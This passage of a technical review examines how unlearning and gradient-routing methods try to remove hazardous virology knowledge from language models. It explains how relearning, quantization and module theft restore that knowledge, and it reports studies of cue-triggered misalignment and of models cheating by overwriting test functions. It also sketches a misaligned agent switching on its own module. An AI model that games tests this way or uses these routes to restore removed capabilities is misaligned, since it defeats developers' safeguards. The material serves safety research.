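Relearning undid both methods. NPO held up slightly better against it, but left the model unable to solve any school mathematics problems. NPO's weakness against unrelated training is more worrying for a company that lets customers fine-tune, because a customer teaching the model arithmetic could accidentally restore its knowledge of pathogens.

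RMU's good result in the fourth column may not hold for other models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on only ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Fan and colleagues used about 8,000 examples and did not see that effect. The models and training settings differed, and a developer can't tell in advance which result its own model will resemble.

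Comparisons between methods can also mislead. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models trained with the methods that looked best before a relearning attack recovered the most removed knowledge after it. Some models recovered almost nothing, but only because unlearning had destroyed them. One model wrecked by gradient ascent did improve on the forbidden questions under attack, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55%, because the attack had partly repaired the model rather than uncovered a hidden fact. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended the WMDP benchmark to address both problems by trying to extract the removed information and by asking harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

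*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why relearning is so quick. Existing unlearning methods mainly change a model's internal activity along the directions in which it varies most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation last longer, and a method that targets these directions reduced recovery on WMDP. Another approach trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that most methods designed for robustness resisted attacks better, though one, TAR, badly damaged the model's written answers.

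Progress has been modest so far. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored far better than its rivals on TOFU before any attack, but the paper reports that it does worse after the model is fine-tuned once on the forget set. Models treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned the forgotten data more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model retrained without that data. Both tests used facts that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning, which should have made them easier to erase.

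### Recovery through rounding

An attacker may not need any data. Quantization means storing weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and people do it routinely to models they download. In a simple version, each weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| ÷ 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits per weight and max|w| is the largest weight in the block. If that is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 10. Both values round to 0, so rounding wipes out the change. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the two values stay distinct.

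Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a whole model's weights to lower precision can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Unlearning usually changes the weights very little to avoid damaging other abilities, so the original and unlearned weights often round to the same values. With unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

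One model had learned the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, its score for reciting passages fell from 99.8 to 13.0, about the same as the score of a model never trained on the books. When the unlearned model was quantized to 4 bits, the score rose to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits. A test of only the full-precision model would have suggested that unlearning had erased its knowledge of the books.

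Zhang and colleagues prevented most of the recovery by taking larger training steps only in the parts of the network that mattered most for the forbidden text. However, the method was very sensitive to its settings, and in one case the model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Quantization seems to undo the removal of books and articles more than the removal of hazardous knowledge. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with NPO, 4-bit rounding raised the model's knowledge of the books from 2.1 to 30.3 but left its WMDP score at 28%. RMU's WMDP score didn't rise either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rounding also failed to restore what gradient ascent had removed from a 6-billion-parameter model. That may be only weak evidence for gradient ascent, since Zhang and colleagues saw the same result in models that had also lost all their useful knowledge.

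Newer methods do better on this test. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for reciting news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits, compared with a rise from 0.3 to 33.2 for one of Zhang and colleagues' NPO models on the same benchmark. Methods that change only selected layers have had more trouble. *TULIP* (2026) reports strong results at 8 bits and weaker ones at 4, probably because the change is too localised to survive coarse rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also found that 4-bit models generally retained more of the knowledge meant to be erased. The check takes little compute, so a developer can at least run it before releasing a model.

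### Copying the outputs into a new network

All these failures might mean only that nobody has found the right loss function. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic possibility that changing a model's outputs, however well, can't erase its knowledge.

Researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the English-only model, so its weights still held something useful that didn't appear in its outputs.

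A third model started with random weights and was trained to match the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the model trained only on English. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, so knowledge that never shows up in those outputs mostly isn't passed on.

Developers don't have an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted knowledge with ordinary unlearning and trained student models to imitate the result. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. But they also inherited their teachers' faults. In an arithmetic test, the models were supposed to keep addition and lose multiplication. The teacher made with the unlearning method RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it should still solve, compared with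 80% for the one made with MaxEnt. The RMU student was also less robust than the MaxEnt student.

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method is called UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distill on outputs. It damages a copy of the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

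N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on wanted material. Raising α makes the student harder to attack but increases the compute needed to repair it.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be the bigger advantage, because a developer doesn't have to find every virology paper. For a frontier model, though, even 60% of a training run is very expensive. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, since unlearning the teacher first adds little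 to the cost.

The evidence is weaker for real hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO made unlearning with both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse under seven kinds of attack. But its models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other robust methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data, compared with 20% to 35% in the language and arithmetic tests. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with a longer run. Korean is also easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

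UNDO leaves the developer with three models, and only the student has lost the knowledge. The original still has all of it, and a short fine-tuning would restore it in the suppressed teacher. A developer that wants to keep no model with the knowledge has to delete both, along with any copies it saved during training. If it keeps the original for a vaccine laboratory, as Li and colleagues proposed, it still has to keep that model secure.

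### Aiming at the right part of the network

If ordinary unlearning only blocks access to a fact, a more precise method might find where the fact is stored and change it there. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with facts about which sport an athlete plays. In the models they studied, some MLP layers look up the sport when the athlete's name appears, and later parts of the network extract it and turn it into an answer.

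Popular tools for locating facts measure which components affect the output most, and they tend to identify components in the extraction stage. Changing the weights there often worked no better than changing the whole model. Guo and colleagues instead trained small classifiers to read the athlete's sport from each layer's activity, and identified the lookup layers as those where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then changed only those layers, replacing the correct sport with a wrong one.

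The edits at the lookup stage held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions as multiple choice. They also held up better under an attack like Deeb and Roger's. When the researchers retrained the models on half of the edited facts, the models relearned the other half slowly or not at all. This is encouraging because the models had learned these facts in pretraining. But in the main tests the researchers edited 16 or 64 facts of one simple kind, and they first had to work out how the models recall them. Virology includes procedures, judgement and thousands of facts, and nobody has located a lookup stage for a subject like that.

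Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, aims instead at sparing harmless knowledge nearby. The method records a layer's activity on harmless questions from the same field and finds the directions V that account for 95% of it. It then passes every change to the weights through the projection

P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Activity that lies entirely along the harmless directions becomes zero under P, so the change has no effect on it. Within that limit, the method runs gradient ascent on texts about hacking. In the layers Ronchetti chose, the harmless directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left plenty of room.

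Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% after this treatment, and the model still answered every matched harmless request. When a harmless question and answer preceded the hazardous request, compliance was 37.4% before the treatment and 15.8% after it. The drop for Gemma-3-4B was much smaller, from 30.6% to 23.3%.

These figures measure how willing the model is to comply. Its knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen's score on the WMDP hacking questions falling from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused anything to begin with, kept complying. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it was already inclined to give. Only Granite-4.2-3B lost much hazardous knowledge. Its score dropped from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

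Ronchetti tested relearning by fine-tuning the Qwen model for 100 steps on 200 passages, and its hacking score didn't recover. But unlearning had lowered the score in that test by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of the 1,987 questions, so there was almost nothing to recover and the result can't support the claim of durable resistance. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin. The paper doesn't compare the method with RMU or NPO.

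### What counts as erased

No experiment can establish that a model meets Deeb and Roger's absolute definition, because a failed attack may only have been a weak one. When they attacked RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, they tried many more learning rates and lengths of training than usual, and the model became as accurate as the original model did after the same training. An evaluator who tried only the first few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

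Unlearning can't reasonably be expected to resist every attack, since even a model that never saw a virology paper can still learn from one. A more useful standard is that restoring the capability should take an attacker as much work as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues measure robustness this way, reporting what share of the gap between an unlearned model and a filtered one their method closes. A claim of erasure therefore needs to state what data the attacker has, how much training they can do and how many settings they can try, and, as with filtering, which test was used.

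An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed service can't fine-tune the model or round its weights, so RMU might be enough to stop many such users, though Deeb and Roger cite hand-written jailbreaks that got past it. If the company also sells fine-tuning, an attacker can train the model on a few hundred examples. If the weights are open, an attacker can use every method described in this section.

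Some knowledge may come back without an attacker restoring it, because the model can work it out. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used unlearning to try to remove 20 well-known algorithms from three models, then gave the models problems that needed them. Without hints, 11 of the 20 came back in at least one model, and the harder algorithms came back less often. The unlearning may have been incomplete, so the models may have remembered some of these algorithms rather than reinvented them. This makes little difference to the developer, since the model has the algorithm either way.

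Current evidence suggests that a developer can use little compute to make virology knowledge harder to reach in a trained model, but that a short fine-tuning run will probably restore most of it. Getting close to a model that never learned virology requires a method like UNDO, which takes more than half the compute of retraining and has so far worked fully only for removing Korean and arithmetic.

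## Whether the module holds the whole capability

Gradient routing should avoid the trouble with unlearning, because the developer decides in advance where the model will store its knowledge of virology. But the general weights may learn some virology too, and deleting the module would not remove it. A developer that overlooks this could publish a model it wrongly believes to be safe.

Part of a capability can end up outside the module for four reasons. Some virology papers carry no label, so they train the general weights too. Virology also overlaps with ordinary biology, which the developer wants to keep. After the deletion, other parts of the network may start doing what the module did, especially if somebody trains the model a little further. And a behaviour such as cheating may survive but appear only with particular prompts, so ordinary tests won't find it.

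### How SGTM divides a network

The best measurements of the labelling problem come from SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), the version of gradient routing that *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced in December 2025. In every transformer block, SGTM reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's 2,048 or 4,096 neurons for the unwanted subject, rather than adding new neurons. Together, these reserved parts are the module.

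The developer sorts the training text into three piles: text that a classifier confidently labels as unwanted, text it confidently labels as wanted, and everything else.

| Training text | Module while the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | On | Module only |
| Labelled wanted | Off | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

For text labelled as unwanted, the training program calculates every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero before taking the step:

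θ_module ← θ_module − η ∇L

θ_general ← θ_general

Text labelled as wanted trains the general weights to work without the module. After training, the developer sets all the module's weights to zero.

The 2024 method of Cloud and colleagues blocked signals passing backward through a layer, which also changed what the earlier layers learned. It still let unwanted text update the weights that carry the ordinary neurons' output to the next layer. SGTM prevents those updates without altering the backward signals, so the module learns from an undistorted gradient. It is also stricter than GRAM, which lets the general weights learn from some of the labelled virology data.

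### Measuring leaks with Spanish stories

To test SGTM with missing labels, the researchers translated a collection of English children's stories into Spanish and trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in all. They wanted to keep the model's ability in English and remove its ability in Spanish. They hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories and put those stories in the unlabelled data.

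With 1% of the labels hidden, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter would have, and clearly more than a filter that missed the same 1%. But at the end of training, the SGTM model was only about as good at English as the imperfectly filtered model had been 80% of the way through its own training.

The researchers also measured how much Spanish had reached the general weights. They trained a series of standard models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, then worked out how much Spanish a standard model would need to match the SGTM model with its module deleted. From this they calculated

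leakage = Spanish tokens the standard model needs ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on

With a fifth of the labels hidden, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After its module was deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because each story it misses trains the whole model in the normal way. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the labels hidden.

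Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, it would be an advantage over filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so larger models may need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

The leakage figures may be too low, though, because deleting part of a network can make the right words extremely improbable even if some knowledge about them remains. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by training one adjustment for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. They left the correction out when measuring leakage to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

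Spanish is also an easy case, because nearly every word of a Spanish story identifies it as Spanish, so a module can specialise quickly. A virology protocol in a farming forum looks much more like the text around it. The researchers also chose at random which labels to hide, whereas a classifier would tend to miss many similar posts at once.

### Biology on Wikipedia

A second experiment used labels with natural errors. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article one subject, so an article filed under medicine or geography could contain a lot of biology.

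They compared SGTM with two filters. The loose filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, they trained standard models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute C:

loss = αC^(−β)

From this they calculated each method's compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means that a standard model could reach the same loss with 5% less compute.

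| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the freed training time on other articles, whereas SGTM had a penalty of about 5%. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, though much less than the loose one. Removing articles on the military and warfare produced a similar pattern.

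But most of the missing biology was probably never in the module. With the module still on, the model's penalty on biology was already 85%. Biology articles could train only a tiny part of the network, and that part didn't learn the subject well. This is acceptable to a developer that plans to throw the module away, but a vaccine laboratory would get a model that is poor at biology.

The researchers also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer, that also let biology articles update some shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% with the module on and 88% after deletion. A developer that wants a useful module therefore has to accept more biology in the general weights. Roland and colleagues found the same trade-off with children's stories when they varied how often GRAM's general weights learned from the removable topics.

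### What the other weights can take over

After Cloud and colleagues deleted the neurons they had added, the rest of the network compensated within a few steps of training on ordinary text. A developer wants the network to recover ordinary English this way, but the same process could bring back virology. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly. A developer who prunes has to find the right neurons after training and may well miss some, whereas one who uses routing chooses them beforehand.

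If the remaining weights still hold most of what they need for biology, fine-tuning should restore it quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested this by fine-tuning on a mixture of half biology and half other articles until each model predicted biology as well as one trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Loose filter | 325 | 85 million |
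| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore took seven times as many steps as RMU. That comparison makes SGTM look somewhat better than it is, because fine-tuning usually undoes RMU. Matching the strict filter is more impressive, because the SGTM model had trained on the medical and chemistry articles that the filter removed.

Some of this resistance might have come from SGTM's slightly weaker general knowledge. To check, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models that they had stopped training early, when the models' general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the loosely filtered model. But its biology knowledge returned faster at first, and the researchers acknowledge that the deletion may have removed some of it only superficially.

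A high average loss could also be misleading, because a model could fail badly on a few words and predict the rest as well as ever. In the Wikipedia experiment, the losses rose across biology text in general. With GRAM, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mostly raised the loss on a small set of specialist words. It is reasonable to expect knowledge of a subject to show up in those words, but this result doesn't establish whether the model could still use its general weights to reason about virology in plainer language.

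### The case for absorption

SGTM has low leakage even though the general weights can learn from every unlabelled Spanish story. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which the labelled examples first create useful features in the module. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

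Cloud and colleagues' first evidence came from a 303-million-parameter model in which they let training on the word "California" write to only one of the many numbers that carry information between the middle layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although they had not routed any of those words. They could also make the model write about California by increasing that number.

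This experiment shows that related ideas can gather in one place. It doesn't show that they are missing everywhere else, which is what a developer deleting a module needs to know. How much the general weights learn from unlabelled text depends roughly on three factors:

learning outside the module ≈ number of examples × size of each update × share that reaches the general weights

Cloud and colleagues' account covers the last two. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" more narrowly, for a fall in the share alone, and call a fall in the size of the updates "inoculation".

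*Beyond Data Filtering* looked for a change in the share. The researchers took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, gave it Spanish and English test stories without any masking, and measured the gradient for each part of the network relative to the size of its weights:

relative update = |∇θ| ÷ |θ|

Spanish stories mostly pushed on the module, and English stories mostly on the general weights. Spanish stories also pushed on the module much more strongly than English stories did. Absorption predicts this pattern, and the researchers treat it as confirmation.

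The results for the general weights fit the theory less well. Spanish stories produced gradients on these weights almost as large as those from English stories. The researchers suggest that a gradient's direction may matter more than its size, which is plausible but untested. They took their measurements at the end of training with all the Spanish stories labelled, when the module was most specialised. Early in training, a module has no features that could absorb anything.

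The best practical evidence is probably the test in which Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. With its modules off, GRAM kept much less knowledge of the dual-use subjects than filtering or the adapters did (a compute ratio of 0.60 against 0.85). Absorption would explain the difference, because GRAM's modules were on during training on the unlabelled papers, whereas the adapters were added after the base model had learned from those papers.

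GRAM stayed close to the baseline on ordinary text, so the deletion didn't simply damage the whole model. But the experiment measured where the knowledge ended up and didn't trace how it got there, and smaller updates or a smaller share would explain the result equally well.

### The case against absorption

Nardo argued that a model has no reason to store a dangerous fact twice. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, writing as "the gears to ascension", replied that the module might teach the fact to the rest of the network. Consider a layer that adds the output of an ordinary MLP, E₁, to that of a virology module, E₂. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the signal that passes back to the earlier layers through the two parts is

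g × (E₁′(x) + E₂′(x))

The E₂′ term changes the earlier layers in ways that help the module predict virology. Over many unlabelled papers, those layers could learn to do part of the prediction themselves. The commenter estimated a roughly 63% chance that the network would still learn significantly more of the unwanted behaviour than with filtering, and suggested blocking the signal behind the module.

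Neither SGTM nor GRAM fully prevents earlier layers from learning through the module. SGTM freezes these layers on labelled text, but they still learn through the module on unlabelled text. The low leakage and slow relearning suggest that the effect is smaller than the commenter feared, at least in small models. Still, earlier layers might learn to produce information that is useless without the module but would help anyone training a new one. Relearning would then be faster at the start. This happened with SGTM, but other explanations also fit that result.

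Ward and colleagues looked for SGTM's gradient pattern in GRAFT, but in exploratory experiments with small models, the updates did not separate strongly between the RETAIN and FORGET adapters. They didn't publish the details, so this is weak evidence, though the opposite result would have benefited them.

SGTM also differs from GRAFT in that it trains a network from scratch, so the module can be the first part to learn Spanish. GRAFT adds both adapters to a trained model that probably already has the features it needs to recognise a cheat, and either adapter can use them. Absorption may therefore work better in pretraining than in the later training where models learn to cheat, though nobody has compared the two directly.

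### Isolating cheating without labels

If absorption were strong enough, a developer might not need labels. It could give one adapter a slight head start on cheating and rely on further training to concentrate the rest of the cheating there. Ward and colleagues mention a parallel project from 2026 that tried this on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests.

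The researcher first tried to replace the labels with a steering vector, the average difference in the model's internal activity between about 20 cheating solutions and 20 honest ones. Routing by this vector seemed to eliminate cheating, but a vector built from text about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The cheating examples had come from a different model, so almost any meaningful direction separated them from the model's own attempts. After the researcher fixed this flaw, no vector built without labels was accurate enough to route with.

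The researcher next dropped the routing and trained two LoRA adapters on all the training data, starting one in a direction towards cheating and the other in the opposite direction. With both adapters on, the model's cheating rate was 0.529. After the researcher reset the cheating adapter to its starting values, the rate fell to 0.195.

Absorption may not have caused much of that fall. If the head start had caused most of it, swapping the two starting directions should have made a large difference. When the researcher swapped them, the final model cheated at a rate of 0.22, compared with 0.195 without the swap, which is a small difference for a test with only 32 prompts. Removing half of the new weights probably weakens whatever the model has learned, including cheating.

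### Knowledge with no clean boundary

Even with perfect labels, useful and harmful knowledge would remain entangled. Scientists who design a vaccine need many of the same facts about a virus as someone who wants to make it more dangerous, such as how it enters cells. A developer can put all of virology in a module but can't isolate a harmful part, because no part is harmful by itself. The module would be as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine laboratory, and only the check on who may use it would prevent misuse.

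It is also unclear where virology ends, since it depends on cell biology, genetics and chemistry that the public model should keep. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model did 7% worse on those neighbouring subjects even with the loose filter, which left every medicine and chemistry article in place. When Roland and colleagues filtered with perfect labels, the model's compute ratio on ordinary text was 0.92, compared with 0.99 when the filter missed half of the dual-use text. They think the missed text helped the model with other subjects.

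The overlap can also give a model a capability it never trained on. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws it. They trained the network only on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but the digits from 5 to 9 could also be redrawn accurately from the lists it produced. Filtering the higher digits out of the training data did not prevent this, because all ten digits are made of similar strokes.

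Routing did better in this small case. The researchers trained on all ten digits, sent 0 to 4 to one half of the list and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalised the network for using more numbers than it needed. A second network that could read only the half for 5 to 9 redrew those digits well, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. So routing can sometimes separate things that filtering can't, at least when every example has a label and the developer wants to keep both parts.

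Supporters of gradient routing hope to extend this to knowledge spread too thinly for any filter to catch, such as what a model knows about human society. They would route a few central concepts and rely on absorption to gather the rest. But a module that absorbs everything related to virology will also absorb harmless biology. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment may be partly due to this. Stronger absorption would help with missing labels but worsen the damage to neighbouring subjects.

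Filtering and routing also share a limit seen in the protein models, which recovered some of the missing information from the remaining data. If ordinary biology implies a fact about viruses, deleting a virology module can't permanently remove that fact.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A test of behaviour finds only what its prompts bring out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* how much such a test can miss. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe.

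Training on narrow harmful data can cause emergent misalignment, so the model was tested on general questions such as how to make a quick buck. None of its answers were misaligned, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. For a question about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned, compared with none for the same question about a road trip.

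A second experiment mixed ordinary helpful conversations with programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the general questions. Dubiński and colleagues then told the model to put its answers in a template that looked like Python code, though the questions were still unrelated to programming. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

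A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly while instructing it to give obviously wrong answers. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions without that instruction, but 10.4% of its answers were misaligned when the instruction was included. An instruction to give obvious answers, which means nearly the opposite, still made 2.4% of answers misaligned. The effect was weaker when the training data included written reasoning or came from the model itself. A company's reinforcement learning usually has both features, so these experiments may overstate the problem in practice.

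In a follow-up experiment, another researcher examined the internal activity of such models as well as their answers. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, with a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. Without the prompt, the model seemed to have learned nothing, scoring 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its medical answers matched the bad advice. With the prompt restored, it scored 0.787, slightly more than a model trained without inoculation. Its internal activity also moved about halfway back towards that of the misaligned model.

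So inoculation prompting had hidden the bad medical advice without preventing the model from learning it. It is less clear whether the model also learned broader misbehaviour. With the evil prompt, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 36.8% of general questions, but an untrained model with the same prompt did so 39.7% of the time, so the prompt alone could account for all of the inoculated model's misaligned answers.

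A harmless training prompt was riskier. Some models were trained on the same advice but with neutral statements in the prompt instead, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." When the prompt later said that the Sahara was once green, a statement that wasn't in their training, they misbehaved on more than a fifth of the general questions. The untrained model never did. Companies routinely put facts in their prompts, such as the date or a product description, so a customer could set off this behaviour by accident. But the experiment covered only one model and one set of bad advice.

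None of these experiments used a removable module, but a developer who deletes a module faces the same testing problem. GRAFT's RETAIN adapter could learn to cheat only on prompts with a certain layout. Deleting FORGET would leave that behavior in place, and a test with a different layout would miss it. Ward and colleagues tested their models on the kinds of prompts that had allowed cheating in training, and in one experiment they also told the model to cheat. Hidden cheating would be most likely to appear under those conditions, so GRAFT's low cheating rates are more reassuring than a clean result on general questions would be.

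The cheating that FORGET did learn depended heavily on the prompt. Ward and colleagues took the model trained on the arithmetic game and gave it programming problems in a similar format. With FORGET on, it cheated on 39.6% of them, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. It mostly cheated by copying the expected answers into its code, a trick that the arithmetic game didn't allow. Deleting FORGET lowered the rate to 9.9%.

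They then tried five other formats that were less like the training prompts. In four of them, the model with FORGET on cheated about as often as the original model, and deleting FORGET made it only 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the task. A developer that tested only in those formats would have concluded that the module contained no cheating.

Dubiński and colleagues could design revealing tests because they knew what was wrong with the training data. A developer using GRAFT can partly make up for not knowing this by building tests that resemble the situations in which the monitor flagged cheating. For cheating the monitor never flagged, the developer would have to guess which cue triggers it.

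## What a stored module adds for a thief or an insider

If a module holds nearly everything a model knows about virology, its file is worth stealing. Roland and colleagues measured how easily such a module can go back to work. In their 800-million-parameter GRAM model, they replaced the on-off setting of one module with a dial, t, that could take any value from 0 to 1:

h_out = core(x) + t × module(x)

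Here core(x) is the output of the ordinary MLP, and every other module stays off. As they raised t, the compute ratio on the module's subject rose steadily, reaching about 0.98 for virology at full strength, while the ratio on ordinary text stayed close to 1. A LoRA adapter on a filtered base behaved the same way and reached about 0.95.

They ran this test for the case where a developer wants to give a customer partial access, but the dial works for anyone who has both the model and the module. Turning it requires no training and no virology papers. Each layer adds the module's output to the rest, so someone can cut the module out of the file, copy it back later, and have it work exactly as before, provided the other weights haven't changed.

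### Who could get at the module

The danger depends on where the developer keeps the module. The table covers the case where the module holds the whole capability and, if stored apart, runs only on a separate deployment for approved users.

| Source of the problem | Module in the served model, switched off | Module stored apart | Module deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Needs an approved account or a flaw in the access check | Needs to get into the approved users' deployment | Has nothing to unlock |
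| Thief of the public service's weights | Gets the capability | Gets a model without it | Gets a model without it |
| Thief of everything the developer stores | Gets the capability | Gets the capability | Gets a model without it, unless an old copy survives |
| Insider | Can switch it on or copy it | Needs access to both files | Has to retrain the model |
| Configuration error | Can switch it on for the public | Can do so only if the module is on that machine | Can't restore it |
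| AI agent with internal access | May be able to switch it on for itself | Needs permission to fetch and attach it | Has to retrain the model |

Storing the module separately helps most against someone who copies the weights from the public service. That service probably runs on many machines, and none of them would hold the module. Separate storage doesn't help against a thief who takes both the weights and the module. Some employees will always need access to both to run the laboratory's version, but separate storage reduces the number of people a developer has to trust.

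Keeping the module out of the served model also makes accidents less likely. The dial test suggests that if the module were in the served model, even mistakenly setting the dial to 0.5 would give public users some of the capability. Routine quality checks might not detect the mistake, because ordinary performance wouldn't change.

An approved user can transfer the module's knowledge without stealing anything, by training another model on the model's answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable governments, lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. Deleting the module prevents this kind of transfer too.

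The draft also counts misaligned AI models as insider threats, although it has no defences specific to them yet. An agent that maintains the developer's systems might be able to change the setting that controls its module. This would matter most for the knowledge that Roger wanted to keep from such a model, including how its developer monitors it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security most needs. Rules for what agents may do ranked third in importance, and working out how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness.

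### What it costs to do without the module

A thief who has only the public weights can train the capability back in. Roland and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Pretraining the 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. One pass over the 40 million tokens of virology would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷, or 0.25% of that. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could finish the pass in eight minutes. Adding a new module of 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the model's size, would hardly increase the number of operations needed for the pass.

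Their virology adapter shows roughly what such a thief could achieve, since they trained it with only about one pass of the papers, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A thief with the public weights and the same papers could train one the same way. The next table compares this method with two other ways of training on virology, with costs estimated from the formula above.

| Training on virology | Tokens processed | Share of pretraining compute | Result |
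|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, one pass over 40 million tokens plus ordinary text | 80 million | 0.5% | Compute ratio of about 0.95 |
| GRAM's own module, about three passes during pretraining | 120 million | 0.75% | Compute ratio of about 0.98 |
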